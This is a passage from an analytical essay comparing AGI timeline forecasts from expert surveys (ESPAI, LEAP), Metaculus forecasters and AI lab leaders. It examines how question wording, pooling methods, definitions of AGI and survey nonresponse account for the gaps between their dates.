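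About 50 years of the 2023 gap appears in the raw medians, where respondents put the 50% point for HLMI 20 years ahead and for FAOL 70 years ahead. The exact FAOL date of 2116 is much less certain. Half of the FAOL respondents gave no probabilities beyond 2073, and their median for that year was only 10%, so their contribution to a 50% date depends on the shape of the curves the team fitted. FAOL's date also moved 48 years between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, compared with 13 for HLMI.

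Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap, but they point to several differences between the questions.

Only the HLMI question had a preamble telling respondents to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. Respondents who expected a war or a collapse might therefore have given FAOL a later date. The pooled curves allow a rough check. Adamczewski gives HLMI a 20% chance by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. To delay the 50% date for FAOL to about 2110, respondents would need to see a 37.5% chance of a disruption that prevents full automation, since 62.5% × 80% = 50%. Researchers might conceivably believe that. But then the chance of FAOL should reach 20% when the chance of HLMI reaches 32%, in about 2037, and the survey's 20% date for FAOL is 2051. Disruptions later in the century would fit even worse, because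 they wouldn't delay the early part of the curve. The preamble might contribute to the gap, but it can't be the main cause.

**The questions that came before.** FAOL respondents first forecast the automation of four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Then they named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to go, and dated that as well. Only then did they reach FAOL. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job she can think of will probably give a late date for all jobs. The 2016 answers fit this well. AI Impacts reports a median of 100 years to an even chance for the last occupation and 90 years for FAOL, so the final answer landed close to the one just before it. (It also landed slightly on the wrong side, since all occupations cannot fall before the last one does.)

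This can't be the full explanation either. In 2016, respondents already expected the automation of AI research to take longer than HLMI (50 years compared with 40), even though AI research is one occupation and HLMI covers every task.

In the 2024 preprint of their paper, Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". They also suggest that respondents may have taken "full automation of labor" to mean machines actually replacing workers, although both questions told them to consider whether automation was feasible and ignore whether it would be adopted.

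The jobs that respondents named as the last to be automated are some evidence against the physical explanation. In 2023 the largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. Healthcare practitioners and technicians, the category with the most hands-on work among the top five, had 56. If respondents had seen dexterity as the main obstacle, manual trades should have ranked near the top. It seems more likely that "task" suggests something short and well specified, while "occupation" suggests judgement, responsibility and years of context. If so, some respondents who dated HLMI were imagining something easier than its definition, and 2047 is too early a date for when respondents expect machines to replace AI researchers like themselves.

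The survey team also asked respondents how far their own research area had come towards human-level performance and how long that had taken. Extending the same rate of progress gave a median of 19 years to human level, which is close to the pooled answer of 24 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and far from the 93 years for full automation of labour (FAOL). This only weakly favours the HLMI date, because no one knows how many areas have to reach human level before machines can do everything.

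How late researchers' dates seem depends heavily on which of the two questions a writer cites. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, and six of those gave only HLMI. The researchers' HLMI date is 16 years later than the Metaculus forecast from early 2025, while their FAOL date is 85 years later.

### Pooling many curves into one date

Adamczewski also reran the 2023 analysis with different choices at each step. He gave the HLMI and FAOL answers equal weight, because he sees them as two framings of one question, and got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 2073 date comes almost entirely from merging the two questions, not from correcting a statistical error in the original paper. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in merging them, and an average of two contradictory answers may describe nobody's opinion.

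Adamczewski's other changes barely affect the 50% date. The original team's gamma curves cannot always pass through a respondent's three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through all three points, and the pooled result hardly changed. He also took the median of respondents' probabilities for each year instead of the mean, which moved the early and late parts of the curve but left the middle roughly unchanged. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that two pooling methods gave nearly the same 50% year for their 2019 data.

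How answers are pooled matters in the early part of the curve. If one researcher in ten is certain that AGI will arrive by 2030 and the other nine give it no chance, the mean probability is 10% and the median is zero. ESPAI's respondents disagree enough to produce a similar gap. Among those asked fixed-years questions, the mean chance of HLMI within 10 years was 18.3% and the median was 10%.

In the comparison by 80,000 Hours, researchers and Metaculus were much closer at the 25% mark than at the 50% mark. Part of that near-term agreement comes from averaging the researchers' forecasts, which lets a minority with very early dates pull the combined 25% date forward. The typical researcher is further from Metaculus on the near term than the comparison suggests.

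### The most likely year, the median and "as early as"

Even one person's curve can yield several dates. Suppose a forecaster's waiting time, counted from the start of 2027, follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Let the median wait *m* be 10 years and the standard deviation σ of the logarithm be 0.8. Then:

- The chance of AGI reaches 10% after *m* × e^(−1.28σ), or 3.6 years, in 2030.
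- The most likely moment comes after *m* × e^(−σ²), or 5.3 years, in 2032.
- The median falls after 10 years, at the start of 2037.
- The mean wait is *m* × e^(σ²/2), or 13.8 years, which gives 2040.

A forecaster could truthfully tell a reporter that AGI may come as early as 2030, write a scenario set in 2032, and give a survey team 2037. Her most likely year is 2032 and her median is 2037. She gives AGI only a 21% chance of arriving by 2032.

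The title of "AI 2027" uses the scenario's modal year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* puts Lifland's median at around 2031, about four years later. A reader who took the title as a 50% forecast would have placed his median too early by about as much as the gap between Metaculus's date and the earliest lab leader's.

Readers can make the same mistake with statements by lab leaders. When Amodei writes that powerful AI could be one to two years away, he is describing the early part of a probability distribution. The mid-2026 Metaculus forecast gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by March 2028. An executive who agreed with the whole forecast could say that AGI might arrive by early 2028, and a journalist could compare that with the forecast's median of November 2030 and report a disagreement of more than two years.

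### LEAP's scenario question

A dispute over LEAP shows how a summary can change the meaning of a survey result. In LEAP's first wave, in 2025, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They then forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, presented these forecasts as probabilities, reporting that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

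Bouchard objected that a share of votes is not a probability. One panelist might be sure that progress by 2030 will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and otherwise expect no one to. The second panelist's average expected share is also 23%, so the same answer can reflect different beliefs. She might also answer zero, if she reports the most likely vote instead of the average. Bouchard compared the question to predicting what percentage of volcanologists will say that a particular volcano has erupted. Someone who puts the chance of an eruption at 49% could reasonably answer 0%, because the volcano will more likely not erupt.

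Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the LEAP report, at first defended presenting the results as probabilities, as long as the text made clear that they concerned the best-matching scenario. He said that asking people to predict the panel's verdict let the Institute reward accurate answers to a question that can't be resolved objectively. By 2 December 2025 the Institute had changed the wording in the report and the announcement. The report now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

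Bouchard also objected that even the "slow progress" scenario assumed a lot of progress. It had AI handling about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes. Panelists had no option for stagnation, which Bouchard argued could anchor them on fast progress. Murphy replied that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Metaculus forecasters, who usually give early dates for AI, expected comparable household robots only in mid-2032, which supports Bouchard's objection. Nobody can measure the effect of the wording without a second version of the question. Any such effect would have made LEAP's experts appear to expect faster progress than they do, so it can't explain why experts' dates are late.

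In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of a majority verdict on AGI, which avoids the problem with vote shares. The forecasts still put a date on agreement among panelists rather than on AGI's arrival. If panelists take a few years to accept that AGI has arrived, their forecasts should be later by the same amount.

### How many years of the gap come from wording

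Metaculus users draw a distribution over dates, which is more like the fixed-probabilities form than the fixed-years form. The fairest comparison may therefore be with the researchers who were given probabilities and asked to name years. Their date of 2040 is nine years later than the Metaculus median, which was 2031 in early 2025, so the form of the question could account for about seven of the 16 years between the groups. If the Metaculus format is more like the fixed-years form, the right comparison is with 2057 and the gap grows to 26 years.

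Two findings suggest that wording doesn't explain much more of the gap than this. LEAP's experts also named years, and their median was still 2050, even assuming that AGI arrives this century. Wording also can't easily explain why the gap changes. AI Impacts has kept ESPAI's questions almost identical since 2016, yet Metaculus's date went from slightly later than the researchers' in 2020 to 20 years earlier than theirs in 2022.

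The form of a question should also shift the date by fewer years for people who expect AGI soon. In ESPAI, changing the form doubled the waiting time, which added 17 years to researchers' forecasts. The same doubling would move the mid-2026 Metaculus forecast from late 2030 to about 2035.

Lab leaders' dates are at most four years earlier than Metaculus's, and wording could explain the whole gap, since the difference between a modal year and a median is about that size. Hassabis is the only one of them to have attached a probability of about 50% to a year for AGI, and he chose 2030, which matched Metaculus's date. His later answer of two to three years came without a probability, so it could reflect a change of mind or just a different point on the same probability distribution. Interviewers could find out by asking each executive for the years in which the chance of AGI reaches 10%, 50%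 and 90%, as ESPAI does with researchers, but they rarely ask executives in that form.

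## What counts as AGI, and the gap that remains when the definition is the same

Even if interviewers asked executives for the same three years that ESPAI asks researchers for, the two groups could be giving dates for different events. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said "I do think we're there" about AGI, potentially with the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. A month later, Hassabis said AGI was two to three years away. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that Brockman gave no definition or test. Neither did Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, when he announced that AGI had arrived. The society adds that no generally accepted test exists.

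People disagree about AGI partly because they use the term for two properties. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser distinguishes how general a system is from how intelligent it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, because language models could do tasks they had not been directly trained to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean what he would call superintelligence.

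### Five ways the definitions differ

Definitions of AGI differ in whether physical work counts, how much of the work a system must master, which people it must match, how much it may cost, and whether it must actually be built or only be possible to build. Each of these choices can change a forecaster's date for AGI even if their beliefs about technology stay the same.

How much work a definition requires machines to master probably matters most. Suppose a forecaster expects machines to master ten jobs, one each in 2026, 2027, 2028, 2029, 2030, 2032, 2034, 2037, 2042 and 2060. Asked when machines will master most of the ten, she answers 2032, when they master the sixth. She answers 2042 for 90% of the jobs and 2060 for all of them. Her date for "all" depends only on the hardest job, which is probably the one she is least sure about.

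Real systems have uneven abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores models on a range of cognitive abilities and gives GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. Both do well on tasks that need knowledge but are very weak at storing long-term memories. An average score can rise for years while the weakest ability barely improves, and that ability alone can keep a system from meeting an "all tasks" definition of AGI.

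The cost rule matters less. Suppose an AI system costs $200 for legal work that a paralegal does for $50. At four times the human cost, it meets the cost rule in LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which allows up to five times. It is too expensive to count as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to be cheaper than people. But if its price halves every year, it will match the paralegal's after two years.

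Definitions also differ in whether an AI system must be on the market or only feasible. ESPAI told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. For its narrower milestones, Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get an AI to do it within a year of choosing to. A milestone could therefore count as reached before anyone had built the system. LEAP's definition requires a commercial product, which should come later.

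### The definitions side by side

| Milestone | Physical work | How much of the work | Human standard | Cost limit | What must happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (ESPAI) | Yes | Every task | Human workers | Below human cost | It becomes feasible |
| FAOL (ESPAI) | Yes | Every occupation | Human workers | Below human cost | It becomes feasible |
| General AI (Metaculus) | One assembly task | Four tests | Passes as a person; set scores | None | Public report of the system |
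| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | No | Four easier tests | Passes as a person; set scores | None | Public report of the system |
| AGI (LEAP) | No | 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | Five times human cost | On sale, and most panelists agree |
| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | Not stated | Most economically valuable work | Humans | None | The system exists |
| "Powerful AI" (Amodei) | No, but it can control robots | Most relevant fields | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner | None | The system exists |
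| AGI (Hassabis, January 2026) | Yes | All cognitive abilities | The greatest scientists and artists | None | The system exists |
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Project) | No | AI research | The best human researchers | None stated | A company would prefer it to a human team |

None of these definitions requires companies to have replaced their workers. HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL) also exclude anything that people do better just because they are people, such as serving on a jury.

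Metaculus has the most concrete criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies them from the platform's main question. A single system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test by text, images and audio, with judges who ask difficult questions and try to unmask it;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions when someone gives it suitable robot hardware;
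- average at least 90% on a question-and-answer dataset covering many fields, with no field below 75%;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer.

The system must be integrated enough to, for example, describe its progress while building the car. This rules out a bundle of specialised programs.

The question can resolve through a demonstration of such a system, a confident and credible statement by its developers that it meets the criteria, or a majority vote of a committee made up of the question's author and two AI experts. A lab could therefore settle the question with an announcement, without running all four tests in public. Metaculus forecasters should allow for that, which makes their date a little earlier than the date of a full demonstration.

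*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), the platform's other question, sets a lower bar and does not require a robot. The system must pass an easier Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, pass a common-sense test based on ambiguous sentences, score well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play.

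The two Metaculus questions show roughly how much the definition matters to one group of forecasters. In late October 2025, their median dates were October 2027 for the weaker system and June 2033 for the general system. By mid-2026, the dates were September 2027 and November 2030. Requiring the model car and the harder tests added more than five years to the forecast in 2025 and about three in 2026.

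OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't explain how to measure "most", or whether work on building sites and in hospitals counts. In the charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first and to help it instead, so the definition affects when the promise applies. The charter's example of "close" is a better-than-even chance of success within two years, which amounts to a median date less than two years away. The company has since moved away from the term AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a newer statement of principles by Altman that puts less weight on AGI and more on present concerns.

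Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* sets a much higher bar than the charter. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and it can do anything a person can do through a computer, more skillfully than the most capable humans. It works alone for days or weeks at a time. The hardware that trained it could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, though it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment.

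Hassabis sets the bar higher still. In January he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI must have all human cognitive capabilities, including the highest creativity, such as coming up with a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art. He added physical intelligence at the level of elite athletes, and put such a system five to ten years away. Kantrowitz suggested that people might call that superintelligence, but Hassabis disagreed because individual humans have done all of these things. Kantrowitz also said that Altman had called AGI under-defined and wished everyone could agree that the field had already passed it. Hassabis replied that nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term.

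By October, Hassabis had moved his range from 2031–2036 to late 2028–late 2029, about four years earlier at the midpoint. 澎湃新闻 gives his October definition as all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and Kanchwala gives it as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Neither mentions physical intelligence. Dropping that requirement could account for much of the change, since Metaculus users forecast a date about three years later for the harder question. But Hassabis said he was moving his timeline closer, and neither article reports a new definition, so he probably changed his forecast rather than his definition.

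The AI Futures Project splits progress into several milestones. Lifland and colleagues consider the superhuman AI researcher milestone reached when a company would rather have only its AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers with no AI. Their more demanding milestone is "top-expert-dominating AI", which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* describes as at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This second milestone is what the project means by AGI.

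### A system that proves theorems but cannot fold laundry

A system that proves major theorems but cannot fold a shirt would not meet the definition of HLMI, because folding laundry is a task, or of FAOL, because some people do it for a living. It may still meet the criteria of the main Metaculus question, because a robot that can bolt together rigid car parts might not be able to fold cloth.

Neither LEAP's definition of AGI nor Amodei's definition of powerful AI requires a system to do laundry. A system that can prove theorems but can't do laundry could still fail both, because it may not be a good tax adviser or novelist. It's unclear whether the system could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which depends on how much economically valuable work is physical. If most of that work is done at a desk, the system might qualify once it can do other office work, but if more than half is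 physical, it can't. To count as a superhuman AI researcher, a system needs good judgement about experiments but doesn't need to do laundry.

The system does not meet Hassabis's January definition of AGI. It lacks physical intelligence, and he also said that solving a conjecture falls short of inventing an important one.

The theorem-proving half of this system already exists. AGI Society reports that OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements. According to OpenAI, an internal model generated the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it. In response to the claim that Astra is AGI, the society fairly points out that abilities spread across two systems don't add up to one general system.

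Researchers had expected these abilities in the opposite order. In 2023, ESPAI's respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of folding laundry within ten years, and expected it to solve a Millennium Prize problem much later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025 the median LEAP expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving such a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. A quarter of the panel put the chance below 30%.

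How much a definition can explain about differences in AGI dates depends on which tasks forecasters expect to take longest. Leaving out physical work should bring the forecast date forward only for someone who thinks robots are the bottleneck. A researcher who expected machines to fold laundry before they did deep mathematics had little reason to give a non-physical milestone a much earlier date.

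### The argument that definitions produce the ordering

The argument has three premises:

1. Researchers are dating a harder event than Metaculus forecasters are, and Metaculus forecasters are dating a harder event than lab leaders have in mind.
2. People in each group pay attention to the definition and adjust their dates to fit.
3. People from all three groups who considered the same event would give about the same date.

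If all three are true, the groups don't really disagree. Their dates should then be close together when everyone uses the same definition, and every group should give an earlier date for an easier milestone.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the definition researchers are surveyed on, is probably harder to meet than Metaculus's definition of AGI. HLMI requires machines to do every task more cheaply than people, while Metaculus requires a system to pass four tests, at any cost. Researchers can date HLMI to when it becomes feasible, even if no one has built it yet. This makes HLMI easier to meet, but it is unlikely to outweigh the difference in breadth.

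The lab leaders who have published definitions of AGI use harder ones than Metaculus does. A system could meet Metaculus's criteria by building a model car, answering quiz questions and fooling judges, without producing a theory of physics or doing Nobel-level biology. Yet Amodei and Hassabis give dates as early as Metaculus's or earlier. Only leaders who give no definition, such as Brockman, could be using an easier one.

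There is some evidence that forecasters give later dates for more demanding definitions of AGI. Metaculus users give the harder of their two questions a later date, and Lifland and colleagues expect the superhuman AI researcher before the top-expert-dominating AI. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is less reliable evidence, because its respondents put high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor 69 years apart, although the two definitions describe nearly the same event.

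Premise 3 needs a test in which people with early and late dates consider the same event, or nearly the same one.

### Converting LEAP's date

LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 is the best starting point because its definition is precise and covers only the kind of work that lab leaders usually talk about. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the survey's AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

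The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 62.5% of 80% is 50%. Drawing a straight line between the experts' dates puts that point in mid-2057. A lognormal curve, which rises more steeply at first, puts it in 2056. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047. If their curve has a similar shape, their overall median is about 2053.

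The same conversion moves the experts' 25% date from 2039 to about 2042. In mid-2026, Metaculus gave a 25% chance of general AI, by its own definition, arriving by March 2028, so the two are about 14 years apart even at the 25% mark. In the comparison by 80,000 Hours, the researchers and Metaculus were only five years apart at that mark. Part of that closer agreement came from averaging the researchers' curves, whereas LEAP reports medians.

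The converted dates are approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers, and no single expert need have given both. Suppose three panelists give these answers:

| Panelist | Chance before 2100 | Conditional median | Overall median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 2050 | about 2052 |
| B | 80% | 2035 | about 2042 |
| C | 60% | 2070 | after 2080 |

Combining the median chance of 80% with the median conditional year of 2050 gives an overall date of about 2057, but the median of the three individual overall dates is about 2052. LEAP's figure might move by a similar amount in either direction if it were calculated from the full set of individual answers.

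The panel might also agree that a system is AGI only some time after it is built. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said in 2023 that AGI was here, and three years later people still dispute this. LEAP's numerical thresholds should shorten the argument, but someone would still have to test the system across every office occupation. A delay of up to five years seems plausible, but I don't find it plausible that the delay would exceed 25 years, as it would have to in order to explain the gap between 2057 and the Metaculus date.

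A footnote in the Institute's summary describes the milestone differently, as a commercial system exceeding *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. Anyone who had that definition in mind was estimating the date of a harder milestone.

### An easier event with a later date

In 2023, ESPAI's researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047 of HLMI, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2026, LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance of AGI by about 2057. LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work and allows the system to fail at a tenth of the tasks and cost five times as much as a person. HLMI would therefore easily meet LEAP's capability and cost requirements. If definitions explained the dates, LEAP's experts should have given a year earlier than 2047, but theirs is about ten years later.

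Some of LEAP's requirements are stricter than HLMI's. LEAP requires a product on sale and a panel's agreement, while HLMI only has to be feasible. A respondent could also read "human workers" in the HLMI definition as average workers, a lower standard than LEAP's 90th percentile. Together these differences might add several years to LEAP's dates.

The form of the question may explain more of the gap. LEAP first asks panelists for the chance that AGI will arrive this century, so a sceptic can express doubt before naming a year, much as in ESPAI's fixed-years questions. LEAP's date doesn't seem unusually late compared with the 2057 date for HLMI from those questions, but it seems very late compared with the 2040 date from ESPAI's fixed-probabilities questions.

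Even if 2057 is the right comparison, it is puzzling that LEAP's panelists gave the same date, since they answered two and a half years later, after a great deal of progress in AI, and were asked about an easier event.

The panels differ too. ESPAI invited anyone with a recent paper, while LEAP chose prominent people whom policymakers might consult. LEAP's first report covers 339 of them, including highly cited AI scientists, well-known economists, policy specialists and technical staff at frontier AI companies. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained many of their answers in writing. People who have to write out their reasons may think of more obstacles, or the most prominent people in a field may be slower to expect it to change. No published comparison shows which explanation is right.

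*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found no systematic differences between its computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals in the first three surveys. Nothing in those results suggests that the presence of economists, who might be more sceptical than computer scientists, explains a gap of ten years. However, those surveys didn't include the AGI question, so economists could still differ on it.

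### The same questions for insiders and outsiders

LEAP comes closest to a direct comparison between people who build AI and people who don't. Its industry members answered the same questions as everyone else, and the differences between the subgroups were small and rarely statistically significant.

Insiders and outsiders give about the same answer when they consider the same event, which seems to support premise 3. But both groups expect slow progress. If builders generally held their leaders' views and only differing definitions hid this, a shared definition should have revealed a group of industry members with early dates. One explanation is that the leaders' views are unusual even within their industry. The other is that "industry" in LEAP includes many people who work outside the frontier labs, whose answers could hide a difference among the few who work inside them.

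The experts also disagreed with each other when they shared a definition. Across LEAP's questions, about half of the total variation in forecasts came from differences between forecasters, and half from each forecaster's own uncertainty.

The report also compares the panel with lab leaders, who it says predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. It uses LEAP's "rapid progress" scenario for 2030, the closest of the three to some of those claims. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose that scenario in 2030. If the leaders are right, nearly everyone should choose it. But the leaders never answered the question, and they might not accept the scenario as a description of what they predict. The comparison therefore shows that the experts reject one version of the leaders' claims, but it doesn't measure the gap in years.

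The AI Futures Project provides a closer match. Its top-expert-dominating AI, like LEAP's AGI, is defined by cognitive work, but it is harder to achieve because it must match top experts and cover virtually all tasks. The project's forecasts closest in time to LEAP's are from April 2026, the month LEAP's survey began. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median about a year and a half earlier, from the December 2030 he gave in January to mid-2029. The same shift puts Lifland's median at about 2033. LEAP's experts gave a date more than 20 years later than either of these, for an easier milestone.

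Kokotajlo and Lifland are forecasters, not lab leaders. Their dates still count against premise 3, because the dates fall within the range that lab leaders and Metaculus users give, and Kokotajlo and Lifland state the definition they use.

People disagree even when a milestone leaves almost no room for interpretation. When LEAP asked its panel when AI would reach eight-hour software tasks on METR's benchmark, the median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR rated a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes, about 1.4 doublings short of eight hours. Kokotajlo and Lifland had estimated in April that the task length was doubling every four to four and a half months. At that rate, AI would reach eight hours in about six months, but the experts' median was more than three years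 away.

Most of the panel probably answered before METR published the Mythos result, so some might have given an earlier year if they had answered a week later. The experts also underestimated progress on a mathematics benchmark. In 2025 their median forecast was that AI would score 75% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by 2030, but in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest tier. Different definitions of AGI can't explain that error, because the forecast was about a benchmark score.

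### The gap before and after matching

To estimate the gap under one definition, each group needs a date for LEAP's AGI. The experts' converted date is 2057. Taking off up to five years for slow agreement and up to six for the use of separate medians gives a range of 2046 to 2057. (The second error could also make the true date later, which would widen the gap.)

Metaculus users haven't published a forecast for AGI as LEAP defines it, but their other answers give rough limits. LEAP's AGI is harder to build than the weakly general system, which they expected in September 2027, and should be easier than superintelligence, which their answers place in about January 2030. Because the limits are rough and a system might exist for some time before anyone sells it cheaply enough to meet LEAP's definition, 2029 to 2034 is a reasonable range.

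Among lab leaders, Hassabis and Amodei provide the best evidence because they have written definitions. Hassabis's latest answer implies late 2028 to late 2029. In January, Amodei saw a decent chance of powerful AI within one to two years and a very strong chance within "the next few", which suggests a median no later than about 2030. Both were describing systems more capable than LEAP's, so 2028 to 2030 is a cautious range for LEAP's easier milestone.

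| Groups | Gap with each group's own definition | Gap with LEAP's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers or experts, and Metaculus | 16 years | 12 to 28 years |
| Researchers or experts, and lab leaders | 17 to 21 years | 16 to 29 years |
| Metaculus and lab leaders | 0 to 4 years | −1 to 6 years |

The middle column uses HLMI for the researchers. The ranges in the right column compare the latest date in one group with the earliest in the other, so the extremes are unlikely. The midpoint of the first range is 20 years, slightly more than the gap before the definitions were matched. At the low end, a shared definition removes four of the 16 years between researchers and Metaculus, but it could just as easily add several.

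The right-hand column replaces ESPAI's researchers with LEAP's experts. If LEAP's experts are more sceptical, this change could hide a real effect of the definition. Suppose ESPAI's researchers would have put LEAP's AGI in 2040, seven years before HLMI. Their gap with Metaculus would then be six to 11 years, so definitions could account for roughly a third to two-thirds of the original 16. That is possible, but these researchers would have to be 17 years more optimistic than LEAP's experts about the same event, and see physical work, cost and the last tenth of tasks as the main obstacles. In 2023, however, they expected machines to fold laundry long before solving a Millennium Prize problem.

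The gap between Metaculus and lab leaders is small, so differences in definition could account for a larger share of it. The main Metaculus question includes car assembly and harder tests, which add about three years to the platform's date. Part of that delay wouldn't apply to a lab leader who ignores robots. But Amodei and Hassabis set a higher intellectual standard for AI than Metaculus does, which should make their dates later. Posting LEAP's exact definition as a Metaculus question and asking lab leaders for their median dates under it would show which effect is larger.

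## Who ends up in each group

Experts and Metaculus forecasters give dates 12 to 28 years apart even for the same milestone. Some of that gap may be a selection effect, which is a difference between groups that comes from who joins or responds, not from anything people learn as members.

Researchers choose whether to answer a survey, platform users choose which questions to forecast, and some people choose to found or join a company that aims at AGI. Selection at each of these points predicts something different:

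- If opinion affects who answers surveys, researchers who ignored the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) would have given different dates from those who replied.
- If interest in AGI draws people to forecast it, volunteers should give earlier dates than equally skilled forecasters whom someone else recruited.
- If belief in early AGI draws people into AI labs, they should already have early dates on the day they arrive.

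### Who answers ESPAI

About 85% of the researchers ESPAI reached in 2023 did not reply. Grace and colleagues took random samples of 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not, and looked up public information on their gender, region, citations, PhD start year and type of employer.

Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Zhang and colleagues similarly found in 2019 that their respondents had lower h-indexes (a measure of output and citations) and were more likely to be academics than non-respondents.

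These imbalances affect the date only if the missing people would have given different answers. Most of the traits had no statistically significant link with the dates people gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The exception was region, as respondents who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents.

The lack of statistical significance is only weak evidence of no difference, because the groups were small. To test the effect of citations, the team split respondents into four groups of 53 to 63 people. If individual dates have a standard deviation of 30 years, the averages of two such groups would have to differ by about 11 years for a standard test to detect it. Highly cited authors could easily give dates five years earlier or later than less cited ones without the difference being significant. The same is true of industry researchers.

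### Correcting for the missing researchers

The regional imbalance is the easiest to correct. The regional comparison of HLMI dates included 1,609 people, of whom 624 (39%) had studied in Asia as undergraduates. If this group was 84% as likely to respond as the average, its true share of the field is 39% ÷ 0.84, or about 46%. Its dates were 11 years earlier than those of the other respondents, so raising its weight by seven percentage points moves the average by 0.07 × 11, or about 0.8 years, from 2047 to 2046.

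The paper applies the 84% figure to people in Asia, while AI Impacts applies it to people who did their undergraduate degree there, which is the group with the earlier dates. Someone who graduated in China and now works in California belongs only to the second group. The difference hardly matters for the comparison with Metaculus, because even a sample made up entirely of people who had studied in Asia would give a date of about 2040, nine years later than the date forecast on Metaculus in early 2025.

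Reweighting can't correct for opinions that don't follow any recorded trait, but we can calculate how unusual the non-respondents would have to be. Suppose the 15% of the field who responded average 2047, and the whole field would average 2031, the Metaculus date. The 85% who didn't respond would then have to average 2028, only five years after the survey. So nonresponse can't be the main reason that researchers' dates are later than the platform's.

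The regional difference is fairly robust. It appeared in ESPAI's 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, and in the 2019 survey until the analysis accounted for how the questions were asked. Nobody seems to know the cause. Region may also have affected who replied in 2019, when Zhang and colleagues wrote again to everyone who had answered in 2016. Asian graduates made up 14% of those who replied and 29% of those who didn't. The team could match 49 people to their 2016 answers, which gave an aggregate date of 2062. That is four years later than the date for the full 2016 sample, calculated the same way, but with so few people the gap could be due to chance.

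### Objections to the sample

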